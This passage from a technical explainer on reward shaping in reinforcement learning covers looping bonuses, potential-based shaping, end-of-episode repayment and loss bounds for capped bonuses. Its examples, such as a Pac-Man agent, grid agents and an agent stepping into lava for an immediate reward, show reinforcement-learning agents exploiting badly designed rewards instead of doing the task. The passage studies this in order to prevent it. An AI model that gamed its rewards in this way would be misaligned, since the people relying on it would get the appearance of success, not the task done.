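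If each target had given its bonus only once per race, the agent would soon have used up the three in the lagoon and had a reason to go round the course, but only to hit other targets. As with the reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the code would need to tie the flag to the target's position, not to the object. The agent might have taken long detours for targets off the fastest line, and it could have stopped after the last one without crossing the finish, because the designer had left out a reward for winning and a cap would not add one.

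### Rewards for lasting longer

Some rewards arrive for as long as a condition holds, so the agent can keep collecting them without repeating a particular action. Zhai and colleagues tested this in their Pac-Man game by adding a reward of 1 for every move that Pac-Man survived. As in their other versions, a win was worth 10 and a loss −10. The game's one ghost always took the shortest path to Pac-Man.

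The table shows the percentage of games won after different amounts of training, averaged over 1,000 test games.

| Added reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 1 per food pellet and 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

After 2,500 episodes, the agent with the survival reward won 12.9% of its games, compared with 98.4% for the agent with the food reward alone. It also did far worse than the agent with no added reward. Zhai and colleagues report that it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and that the ghost eventually caught it.

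The loop formula partly explains this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in Zhai and colleagues' grid example, surviving forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, as much as an immediate win. Eating the last pellet ends the game and with it the survival reward. But an agent next to the last pellet would get both the win and the food reward by eating it, slightly more than 10 in total, so the formula alone doesn't predict that the agent should avoid winning.

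Risk probably explains part of the gap. Going after food can bring Pac-Man closer to the ghost, and if he is caught, he now loses 10 points and all later survival rewards. The win rate was also still rising when the experiment ended, so some of the gap may reflect slower learning. I'd like to see the experiment run for much longer, because a win rate that levelled off at 30% would suggest a settled preference for dodging, while one that reached 95% would suggest that the survival reward mainly delayed learning.

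Capping the survival reward at once per episode would have fixed the problem, but it would also have defeated the reward's purpose. Pac-Man would get 1 point for surviving his first move, which almost any policy achieves, so the agent would effectively learn from the food reward alone. Rewarding survival for a fixed number of moves, such as the first 50, would preserve more of the intended guidance. The agent would learn to avoid an early death but would get no further reward just for staying alive after move 50. With $\gamma$ close to 1, though, an agent that could win in 40 moves might delay eating the last pellet until move 50 to collect the remaining survival reward.

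One reward function in Wang and colleagues' experiments had both capped and repeatable bonuses. For one training run on the 8-by-8 grid, the language model wrote once-per-episode bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and it coded both flags correctly. It also added 0.01 for each step on which the agent was holding the key. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this per-step reward can add up to a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is five times the bonus for picking up the key and more than the agent can get for reaching the exit. The flags didn't limit the per-step reward because each flag limits only its own bonus.

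After a trial of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The language model then revised the function, and the success rate in the next trial was 67%. The revision removed the reward for holding the key, but it also added a bonus for getting further right than before in the episode, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The new bonus works like the record-distance cap for the bicycle, and it runs out because the grid has only a few columns. It may still draw the agent towards the dividing wall before it has the key.

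### Spotting a loop during training

An agent in a loop tends to collect a lot of reward without completing the task. Wang and colleagues use a program that automatically alerts the language model when the average training reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%.

A false warning can do harm. In a separate test with three training runs per task, Wang and colleagues removed the warning. The success rate rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task with a locked door, but barely changed on the 8-by-8 key-and-door task, going from 93% to 95%. They suspect that false alarms had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. Three runs is very few for a task where results vary this much, so the size of the improvement could easily be luck.

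A false alarm could happen with capped bonuses. In St-Arnaud and colleagues' version of the task, the bonuses are 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door. An agent that has learned to open the door but hasn't yet found the exit receives 0.6 per episode and never succeeds, which is enough to trigger the warning. Yet it may need only a little more training to solve the task. Counting how often an agent collects each bonus in an episode would distinguish this agent, which collects each one once, from an agent in a loop, which collects the same one dozens of times.

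## Potential-based shaping and why it preserves the best policy

If the circling bicycle had lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it, the laps would have been pointless. Potential-based shaping applies this idea to every step of every task. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which should be higher for states closer to success. On a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives the task reward plus

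$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on Ng and colleagues' paper gives an example without discounting. Four squares lie in a row in front of a goal. Each move between squares has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, the total reward for a step forward and back rises from −2 to 1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth forever. If the designer instead gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move between squares still gets an extra 3, but a backward move loses an extra 3, so the total is −2 again.

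### The theorem

*Policy invariance* means that a change to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies the same. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem says which added rewards guarantee it. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, fixed probabilities for where each action leads, and a discount factor below 1. The added reward $F$ may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The theorem has two directions:

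- **Sufficiency.** If $F$ has the form above for some potential $\Phi$, the task has the same optimal policies with $F$ as without it. This holds for any potential, however badly chosen, and for any transition probabilities and task reward.
- **Necessity.** If $F$ does not have this form, there is some combination of transition probabilities and task reward for which adding $F$ changes the optimal policy.

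When $\gamma = 1$, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state that the agent can't leave and where it gets no further reward. Otherwise returns could grow without limit.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. Its shaping rewards, discounted back to the start, are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big].$$

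The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which leaves $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. For $n$ steps, this *telescoping sum* is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term on the right as long as the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't influence because it hasn't acted yet. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, which proves that the potential-based form is sufficient to preserve the best policy.

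It also proves the stronger result that the whole ranking of policies stays the same, so a policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best under the shaped reward is also within 0.01 of the best under the specified objective. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) add in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the sum holds for each episode, so the ranking also stays the same when the agent sees only part of the state.

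*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the steps of a loop can earn shaping rewards, but looping doesn't raise the total. This corrects the claim, sometimes made, that a loop earns no shaping reward. For example, let $\gamma = 0.99$ and let the agent start in a state with potential $\Phi(s_0) = -1$. Standing still earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 if the agent stands there forever. The agent would get the same total whatever else it did, because the discounted shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$.

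### What necessity does not claim

The necessity half of the theorem means that every other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them.

A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, for example, is not a difference of potentials because no later penalty cancels it. In the three-step task from the first section, the bonus does no harm, since the agent needs the key anyway. But suppose the door is already open and the exit is one step away, and the agent can also pick up the key first and then step onto the exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to the exit earns 1, and picking up the key first earns 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The bonus has changed the best policy, and the return under the specified objective falls from 1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues also note that one-time milestone bonuses can change which route the agent prefers.

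If $\gamma$ is below 1, the potentials cancel only when the shaping term includes the discount factor. If the designer adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, each step leaves a remainder of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, so the agent earns a little extra for every step it spends in a high-potential state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the cancellation differently, by summing the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state. These counts drop out for any transition probabilities when the added reward is potential-based, but only for particular probabilities when it has another form. A designer who knows the probabilities can therefore find other rewards to add without changing the best policy, such as one whose expected value is the same for every action in every state of a task that never ends. Skalse,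 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, including doubling the task reward. But designers usually use reinforcement learning because they don't know the transition probabilities, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on them is more useful.

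### The key as a loan

In the three-step task, let the potential be 0 without the key, 0.2 with it, and 0 once the episode has ended. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping rewards are:

| Step | Event | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the key | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Unlocks the door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 | −0.018 |
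| 3 | Reaches the exit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | −0.162 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the return is still 0.81.

The shaping rewards work like a loan. The agent receives 0.18 for the key, loses 0.02 in interest on each further step on which it holds the key, and repays 0.2 at the end. Without the interest, the agent could gain by delaying its exit, because discounting reduces the weight of a later repayment. If the agent wastes two steps after picking up the key, it loses 0.02 three times instead of once, and its discounted shaping rewards still add up to zero.

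The agent receives a reward of 0.18 for picking up the key. If it then drops the key on the next step, it receives −0.2, which is −0.18 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel.

A reward that adds up to zero can still help because of when it arrives. The agent receives 0.18 the first time it picks up the key, perhaps thousands of episodes before it first finds the exit. An algorithm that updates its estimates after every step can use that reward immediately. The later negative rewards arrive in other states and take time to affect the agent's estimate of the value of picking up the key.

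### When the episode ends

In the proof above, the task runs forever, so $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ vanishes. Real episodes end after a finite number of steps, so this term depends on the final state. If the exit also had a potential of 0.2, the agent in the table would keep 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 0.146.

Grześ gives an example in which this reverses the best policy. From a state with potential 0, the agent can step into either of two end states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent should choose the first whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first is worth 900 and the second 109.

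The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds, an *end-of-episode repayment*. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, which can differ between routes. If $\gamma = 1$, any potential works as long as all end states share it. With a discount factor below 1, a shared potential of 5 would still reward the agent for finishing sooner, since its discounted value after $n$ steps, $5\gamma^n$, falls with every extra step.

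According to Grześ, the rule also applies when an episode stops because time has run out. An agent holding the key at that moment loses the 0.2, although the same state keeps its potential of 0.2 in episodes that continue. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, however, set the potential to zero only when the agent reaches the goal or dies, not at their time limit of 324 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the final potential to about 4% of its value by then, so the possible distortion is small. With a limit of 20 steps, about 82% would remain.

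*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images. It treats the zero-potential rule as the only requirement in tasks with finite episodes.

Suppose one agent fetches the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square from the exit, while another never moves. Once the final potential is subtracted, both have the same return. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that this holds for all episodes that miss the goal, so an agent can't learn from its return how close it came. They deliberately leave the final potentials in place for the learner that explores, and train a second learner on the same experience using only the task reward. The second learner still converges to the optimal policy.

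### Shaping as a first guess

Many algorithms learn *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning (a standard algorithm of this kind) moves the old estimate towards a new one based on the step's outcome, by a fraction of the difference called the learning rate.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its initial Q-values are higher than the first agent's by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

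To see why, let $Q$ be the first agent's table, and suppose the second agent's table is still $Q + \Phi$. The first agent's error on a step with task reward $r$ is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second agent's error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ doesn't depend on the action, we can take it outside the maximum, and the two expressions are identical. The tables therefore still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$.

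Within a state, that difference is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action looks best or by how much. An agent therefore behaves the same in both cases, whether it always picks the best-looking action, uses ε-greedy, or uses soft-max, which picks better-looking actions with higher probability.

In the key example, the potential of 0.2 is equivalent to starting every Q-value at 0.2 in states where the agent holds the key. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice about initial values. The equivalence also explains the zero-potential rule. The agent can earn nothing after an episode ends, so any starting value other than zero would be wrong there.

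So shaping speeds up learning by giving the agent a better starting point. The shaping rewards continue throughout training, but they add no information beyond the initial guess, which experience gradually overrides. If an agent often fetches the key and never finds the exit, its value estimates for states with the key fall from 0.2 towards 0, and its incentive to fetch the key weakens. A one-time bonus of 0.2 would keep attracting the agent to the key for as long as the designer kept it in place.

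The ideal potential for each state is its true value under the optimal policy. With the three-step task's values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as potentials, every correct step earns a total of 0 (on the last step, the shaping term of −1 cancels the exit's reward of 1). Wasting a step at the start earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. The agent could therefore learn the whole task from immediate rewards alone.

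Even then, the starting Q-values matter. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. If all Q-values start at zero, a correct action that has earned 0 has the same Q-value as an action the agent has never tried. If they start slightly below zero, the first correct action immediately has a higher Q-value than the rest.

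Wiewiora notes that when initial Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When they are too high, the Q-value of each action that returns less than expected falls, and the agent tries others. In environments without randomness, the search time then grows only polynomially.

The equivalence is exact only for agents that store each Q-value separately in a table. Wiewiora extends it to related algorithms, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. It's also hard to initialize a neural network to chosen values, so adding the shaping reward may be more practical there.

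### A potential that falls again after the subgoal

A designer with a list of subgoals might raise the potential at the subgoals and leave it at zero everywhere else. Okudo and Yamada (2021) tested this approach in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* and found that it works poorly.

One of their tasks was a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent earned 1 for reaching a fixed goal, and a third of its moves went wrong at random. Ten volunteers each chose two squares as subgoals, often in the hallways. The learning algorithm was SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Okudo and Yamada measured how many episodes the agent needed before it could reach the goal in under 50 steps:

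| Added reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| Potential raised only at the subgoal squares | 376 |
| Potential that rises at each subgoal and stays up | 35.9 |
| The same, with randomly chosen subgoals | 37.7 |

The potential in the second row satisfies the theorem, but with it the agent needed about seven times as many episodes as it did without shaping.

The formula suggests a reason. The agent earns $\gamma\eta$ for stepping onto a subgoal square, where $\eta$ is the potential there, and loses $\eta$ for stepping off in any direction. If it moves on towards the goal and then steps back onto the subgoal, it earns $\gamma\eta$ again. This shaping is equivalent to starting with Q-values that are high at the subgoal and zero on both sides of it, so after the agent passes the subgoal, the most promising square is still behind it.

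Okudo and Yamada used $\eta = 0.01$ and a goal reward of 1. Their learning rate was also 0.01, so the first success raises the estimate for the final move by only 0.01. Early in training, the subgoal squares therefore look about as good as the move into the goal. This probably explains much of the delay, although they did not test it.

Okudo and Yamada's method sets the potential to $\eta$ times the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in order. With two subgoals and $\eta = 0.01$, the potential goes from 0 to 0.01 to 0.02 and doesn't fall when the agent moves on from a subgoal. This potential depends on the agent's history, but if the state includes flags that store that history, it is an ordinary potential and the original theorem applies. Their proof sums rewards over an infinite future, so it doesn't cover what happens when an episode ends. In episodic tasks, their method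 must subtract the remaining potential from the reward at the end of the episode, as with any other potential.

Ng and colleagues had already used a similar potential in 1999, for a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. They included the number of collected flags, $n$, in the state and used the potential $-t(4.5-n)/5$, where $t$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The potential rises by $t/5$ when the agent collects a flag and keeps that increase afterward.

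The evidence for Okudo and Yamada's method is weaker than the evidence against the simple potential. In the four-rooms task, the simple potential was significantly slower than the other three methods, but the differences among those three were not significant. Random subgoals did almost as well as human ones, perhaps because about 65% of them lay on an optimal route.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. None of the random subgoals in this task lay on a best route. The arm needed 75 rounds of training to reach a 60% success rate with human subgoals, 110 with no shaping, 175 with random subgoals and 189 with the simple potential. The difference between human subgoals and no shaping was not significant, with only ten runs per method. In a third task, steering a ball around obstacles, human subgoals significantly sped up early learning, and the simple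 potential did about as well as no shaping.

### The same best policy, learned or not

The theorem compares policies but doesn't determine which one an agent will have after a limited amount of training. An agent that stops within 0.01 of the best shaped return is also within 0.01 of the best true return, but the theorem doesn't establish how long an agent will take to get that close, or whether it ever will.

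Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much this matters using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy directly, on two 9-by-9 grids from MiniGrid. In one, a wall with a single gap separates the agent from the goal. The other has lava in place of the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a small patch of the grid.

They tried two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and rising to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. They also tried rewarding the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle example. The table shows the results for lava with a 7-by-7 view. The success rate is averaged over all of training, and "early" means the first 500,000 of 3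 million steps.

| Added reward | Average success rate | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Reward for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The first three rows have essentially the same best policies, but their results differ widely. Without shaping, most failed episodes ended with the agent still on the near side of the lava, unable to find the gap. The shortest-path potential helped because the shortest path leads through the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was only just significant with this view but clearer with a 5-by-5 view (79% against 44%). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to the success rate.

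However, it more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava. Both potentials are negative until the goal, and the zero-potential rule applies to death as well as success, so stepping into lava raises the potential to zero and earns a positive reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that step earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding earn the same discounted shaping total, so lava is never the best choice. But an untrained agent reacts to the large immediate reward before it has learned what it loses by dying. The straight-line potential may also have led agents into the lava because the straight line to the goal crosses it.

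Shaping could also prevent learning in an easy task. On the grid with the wall and a 5-by-5 view, all ten agents without shaping learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three went in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had a higher total undiscounted reward (at least 2.51) than episodes that reached the goal (at most 2.14).

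They tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end states, which turned the small per-step reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the per-step reward can't be the whole explanation. They suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The agent may see too little of the grid to estimate the shaped values, or the algorithm's automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere.

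## What a capped bonus adds to the objective

A capped bonus stays in the return because no later deductions cancel it. A short calculation gives the exact amount it adds and an upper limit on how much true return the agent can give up for it.

### The added term

Let $\tau_i$ be the step at which the agent first reaches subgoal $i$ in an episode. On that step the training reward is the task reward plus $b_i$, and on every other step subgoal $i$ adds nothing. Discounting multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the return of the episode with bonuses is

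$$\tilde G = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \sum_i b_i\,\gamma^{\tau_i-1},$$

where the term for subgoal $i$ is zero if the agent never reaches it. Averaging over episodes turns the first sum into the specified objective $J(\pi)$, which leaves

$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) + B(\pi), \qquad B(\pi) = \sum_i b_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau_i-1}\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes under policy $\pi$, and training maximises $\tilde J$. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem only if the state includes the flags, but the formula gives the training return of any policy, including one that doesn't take the flags as input.

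Without discounting, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau_i-1}]$ is the probability of reaching the subgoal. A bonus of 0.2 for a key that the agent picks up in 70% of episodes adds 0.14 to the objective.

With discounting, timing matters too, and the average step isn't enough to work it out. Take $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that always reaches the subgoal at step 11 adds 0.35 to its expected return. An agent that reaches it at step 1 half the time and at step 21 the other half adds 0.56, although its average is also step 11. The early arrivals gain more than the late ones lose, so the bonus can favour an erratic route over a steady one. (A discounted reward at the exit has the same effect.)

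Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, study this quantity, the expected discount at the first visit to a state. They show that multiplying it by each state's reward and summing over states gives a policy's value when each state yields its reward only once. They count the starting state as time 0, so their exponent is the number of steps taken, without the −1. The more common successor representation adds up the expected discounts at every visit, which is the right measure for rewards the agent can collect repeatedly.

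The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In one example, one policy reaches the rewarded square slowly and then keeps returning to it, while another gets there quickly and never comes back. The slower policy ranks higher if all visits count, but lower if only the first visit counts.

Another test compared scoring by total visits with scoring by first visit, using a simulated car that has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. The agent had to choose from a set of ready-made policies with different engine power, picking the one that would reach a given spot soonest. When it scored the policies by total visits, it overestimated their value and picked a poor one, because some of the weaker policies slowed down near the spot and were counted there many times. Its estimates nearly matched the true values when it scored by first visit, and its choice was close to the best.

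### The two charges that a capped bonus leaves out

Potential-based shaping can use the same flag. As in the loan example, let the potential be $b$ times the flag, and 0 once the episode has ended. (Okudo and Yamada's potential is of this kind, with the same $b$ for every subgoal.) If the episode ends at step $T$, some time after the subgoal, the two schemes pay as follows:

| Step | Capped bonus | Shaping with potential b × flag |
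|---|---|---|
| Before the subgoal | 0 | 0 |
| Step τ, when the agent reaches it | b | γb, which is b − (1 − γ)b |
| Each later step before the last | 0 | −(1 − γ)b |
| Step T, when the episode ends | 0 | −b |

The running charge of $(1-\gamma)b$ per step is the interest on the loan, and the $-b$ at the end is the repayment. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is

$$b\,\gamma^{\tau-1} - \sum_{t=\tau}^{T-1}(1-\gamma)\,b\,\gamma^{t-1} - b\,\gamma^{T-1} = 0,$$

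because the charges in the middle add up to $b\gamma^{\tau-1} - b\gamma^{T-1}$. The capped bonus leaves out both the running charge and the final repayment, and that is the whole difference between a reward that provably preserves the best policies and one that doesn't.

The split between the running charge and the final repayment depends on the number of steps between the subgoal and the end of the episode. Without discounting, the running charge is zero and the final repayment cancels the whole bonus. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the repayment cancels 90% of the bonus if the episode ends 10 steps after the subgoal, 37% if it ends 100 steps after, and less than 1% if it ends 500 steps after. In long episodes, nearly all of the correction comes from the running charge, which is easy to dismiss as negligible because it is only a hundredth of the bonus per step.

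Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, prove that potentials can depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, subject to a condition on how the episode ends. The comparison therefore holds even if the designer hasn't added the flag to the agent's inputs, as long as the reward code makes both deductions.

A scheme can also make one deduction and skip the other, as Cipollone and colleagues do for the agent that explores. With a flag potential, their scheme deducts only the running charge, so that agent keeps $\gamma^T b$ if it has reached the subgoal by the end of the episode. This amount depends on when the episode ends but not on when the agent reached the subgoal, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to get there sooner.

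### A detour that makes success less likely

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the exit and there is no discounting. The door is already open, so the agent doesn't need the key. It reaches the exit in 95% of episodes if it goes straight there, but in only 80% if it fetches the key first, because the extra distance exposes it to more hazards. The expected returns are 9.5 and 8.0, so the agent should ignore the key.

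Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 for the key, perhaps because other levels have locked doors. If the agent always reaches the key when it tries, the detour is worth 8.0 + 2 = 10.0, compared with 9.5 for the direct route, so the best policy is now to take the detour. This is true whenever the bonus $b$ exceeds 1.5, the difference between the two true returns.

The switching point also depends on where the hazards are. The calculation above assumes that the additional danger comes after the key. If it all comes before the key, the agent reaches the key and collects the bonus in only 84% of episodes (0.80/0.95), so the bonus has to exceed about 1.78 to change the best policy. A bonus of 2 is still enough, but the margin is smaller (9.68 to 9.5).

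With a flag potential, the agent would receive the 2 at the key and lose it again at the end of every episode, even when it dies. The detour would be worth 8.0, and the agent would skip the key.

### How discounting rewards haste

With discounting, a bonus for a compulsory subgoal can do harm even though every successful agent collects it, because the agent gains by collecting it sooner.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the exit reward is 10 and picking up a key earns a bonus of 5. Either of two keys opens the locked door. One flag covers both keys, so the agent earns the bonus only once. The near key is 2 steps from the start but in the wrong direction, so an agent that picks it up reaches the exit at step 12. The far key is 5 steps from the start but on the way, so an agent that picks it up reaches the exit at step 10.

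| | Near key | Far key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the key at step | 2 | 5 |
| Agent reaches the exit at step | 12 | 10 |
| Discounted exit reward | 3.14 | 3.87 |
| Discounted key bonus | 4.50 | 3.28 |
| Total with the capped bonus | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Total with a flag potential | 3.14 | 3.87 |
| Total with a flag potential, not repaid at the end | 4.55 | 5.62 |

Under the specified objective, the far key gives a higher return than the near key (3.87 versus 3.14). Adding the capped bonus reverses the order, with 7.64 for the near key and 7.15 for the far key. The agent therefore gives up 0.74 of true return, about a fifth of the maximum, to get the same bonus three steps earlier. The best policy switches from the far key to the near key when the bonus exceeds about 3.02.

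Both versions of the flag potential keep the right order. The version without the final repayment also widens the gap, because the amount the agent keeps is worth more when the episode ends sooner. However, this version would not fix the undiscounted detour. When $\gamma = 1$, the running charge is zero, so a potential that the agent never repays is the same as a capped bonus.

The example needs two keys because hurrying to a subgoal does harm only when the agent can reach it in different states and the quickest one to reach is badly placed for the rest of the task. Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent still takes the shortest route in a task without randomness where every route to the exit passes through the same subgoal states in the same order. Hurrying to the first subgoal can't hurt there, because the agent ends up in the same state, with the same distance still to go, however it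 got there. One key could cause a weaker version of the problem if the agent can pick it up from different sides, because it then continues from a different square or direction.

The incentive to rush to the subgoal grows with the distance between the subgoal and the exit. If the exit is 22 steps past the key and $\gamma = 0.9$, an exit reward of 10 is worth only about 1 when the agent gets the key. With a key bonus of 1, getting the key one step earlier is then worth about as much as reaching the exit one step earlier. The agent learns from discounted amounts, so a bonus set to a tenth of the goal reward can have a larger effect than its designer expects.

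### The cap limits the loss

In both examples the agent lost less true return than the bonus was worth. This holds in general. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the specified objective and $\pi_b$ the best policy with bonuses. Since $\pi_b$ is best with bonuses,

$$J(\pi_b) + B(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) + B(\pi^*).$$

Moving terms across gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_b) \;\le\; B(\pi_b) - B(\pi^*) \;\le\; C.$$

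The last step uses only the fact that an episode's total bonus is between $0$ and $C$. So the policy that is best with bonuses has a true return at most $C$ below the highest achievable.

The proof compares two policies and needs no assumption about how the environment works. It also holds for a restricted set of policies, such as those without memory or those a particular neural network can represent, as long as $\pi^*$ and $\pi_b$ are each the best in that set.

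No smaller limit would work for every task. In the detour example, a bonus just above 1.5 makes the agent switch to the key and lose exactly 1.5. Raising the bonus to 2 or to 100 doesn't increase that loss, because the agent has no worse option to switch to. In a task with more options, a larger bonus could increase the loss by making a longer or more dangerous detour worthwhile, and the bound rises with the bonus.

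$C$ needs to be small compared with the return the agent can expect, which may be far below the reward at the goal. If an exit worth 10 is 50 steps away, the best possible return is 6.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.06 with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the second case, a total cap of 0.1 is only 1% of the exit's reward but exceeds the best possible return, so the bound would allow the agent to give up the exit altogether.

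The bound is weak for some well-known reward schemes. In DreamerV3, the bonuses total at most 11 and a diamond is worth 1, so the bound rules nothing out. In the MineRL competition, the bonuses total at most 547 and a diamond is worth 1,024. If only the diamond counts and even the best policy finds one in fewer than 53% of episodes, the bound still allows a total loss. The real loss is probably much smaller in both cases, because most of the items lead towards a diamond anyway, but the cap doesn't guarantee this.

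Capping each bonus gives a much weaker guarantee than capping the total. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, in undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps, an agent that maximises a substitute reward loses at most $2H$ times the largest difference between the substitute and original rewards on any one step. For a bonus of 0.2 and 100 steps, this bound is 40. The factor of 2 allows for differences in both directions, but a bonus only adds reward, so the loss is at most 20. If the agent can earn the bonus only once, the loss is at most 0.2.

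*Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding bound for discounted rewards. It adds a term to the reward at every step that encourages the agent to act less predictably. If that term is never larger than $b$, the best policy for the modified reward falls at most $b/(1-\gamma)$ short of the best possible value under the original reward. With $b = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 20.

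A repeatable bonus can reach that figure, because a loop that gives 0.2 on every step is worth 20. If a flag limited the same bonus to once per episode, the agent could lose at most 0.2 because of it. A repeatable bonus can also make the agent delay finishing, while a discounted capped bonus makes it hurry to the subgoal.

### What the bound doesn't cover

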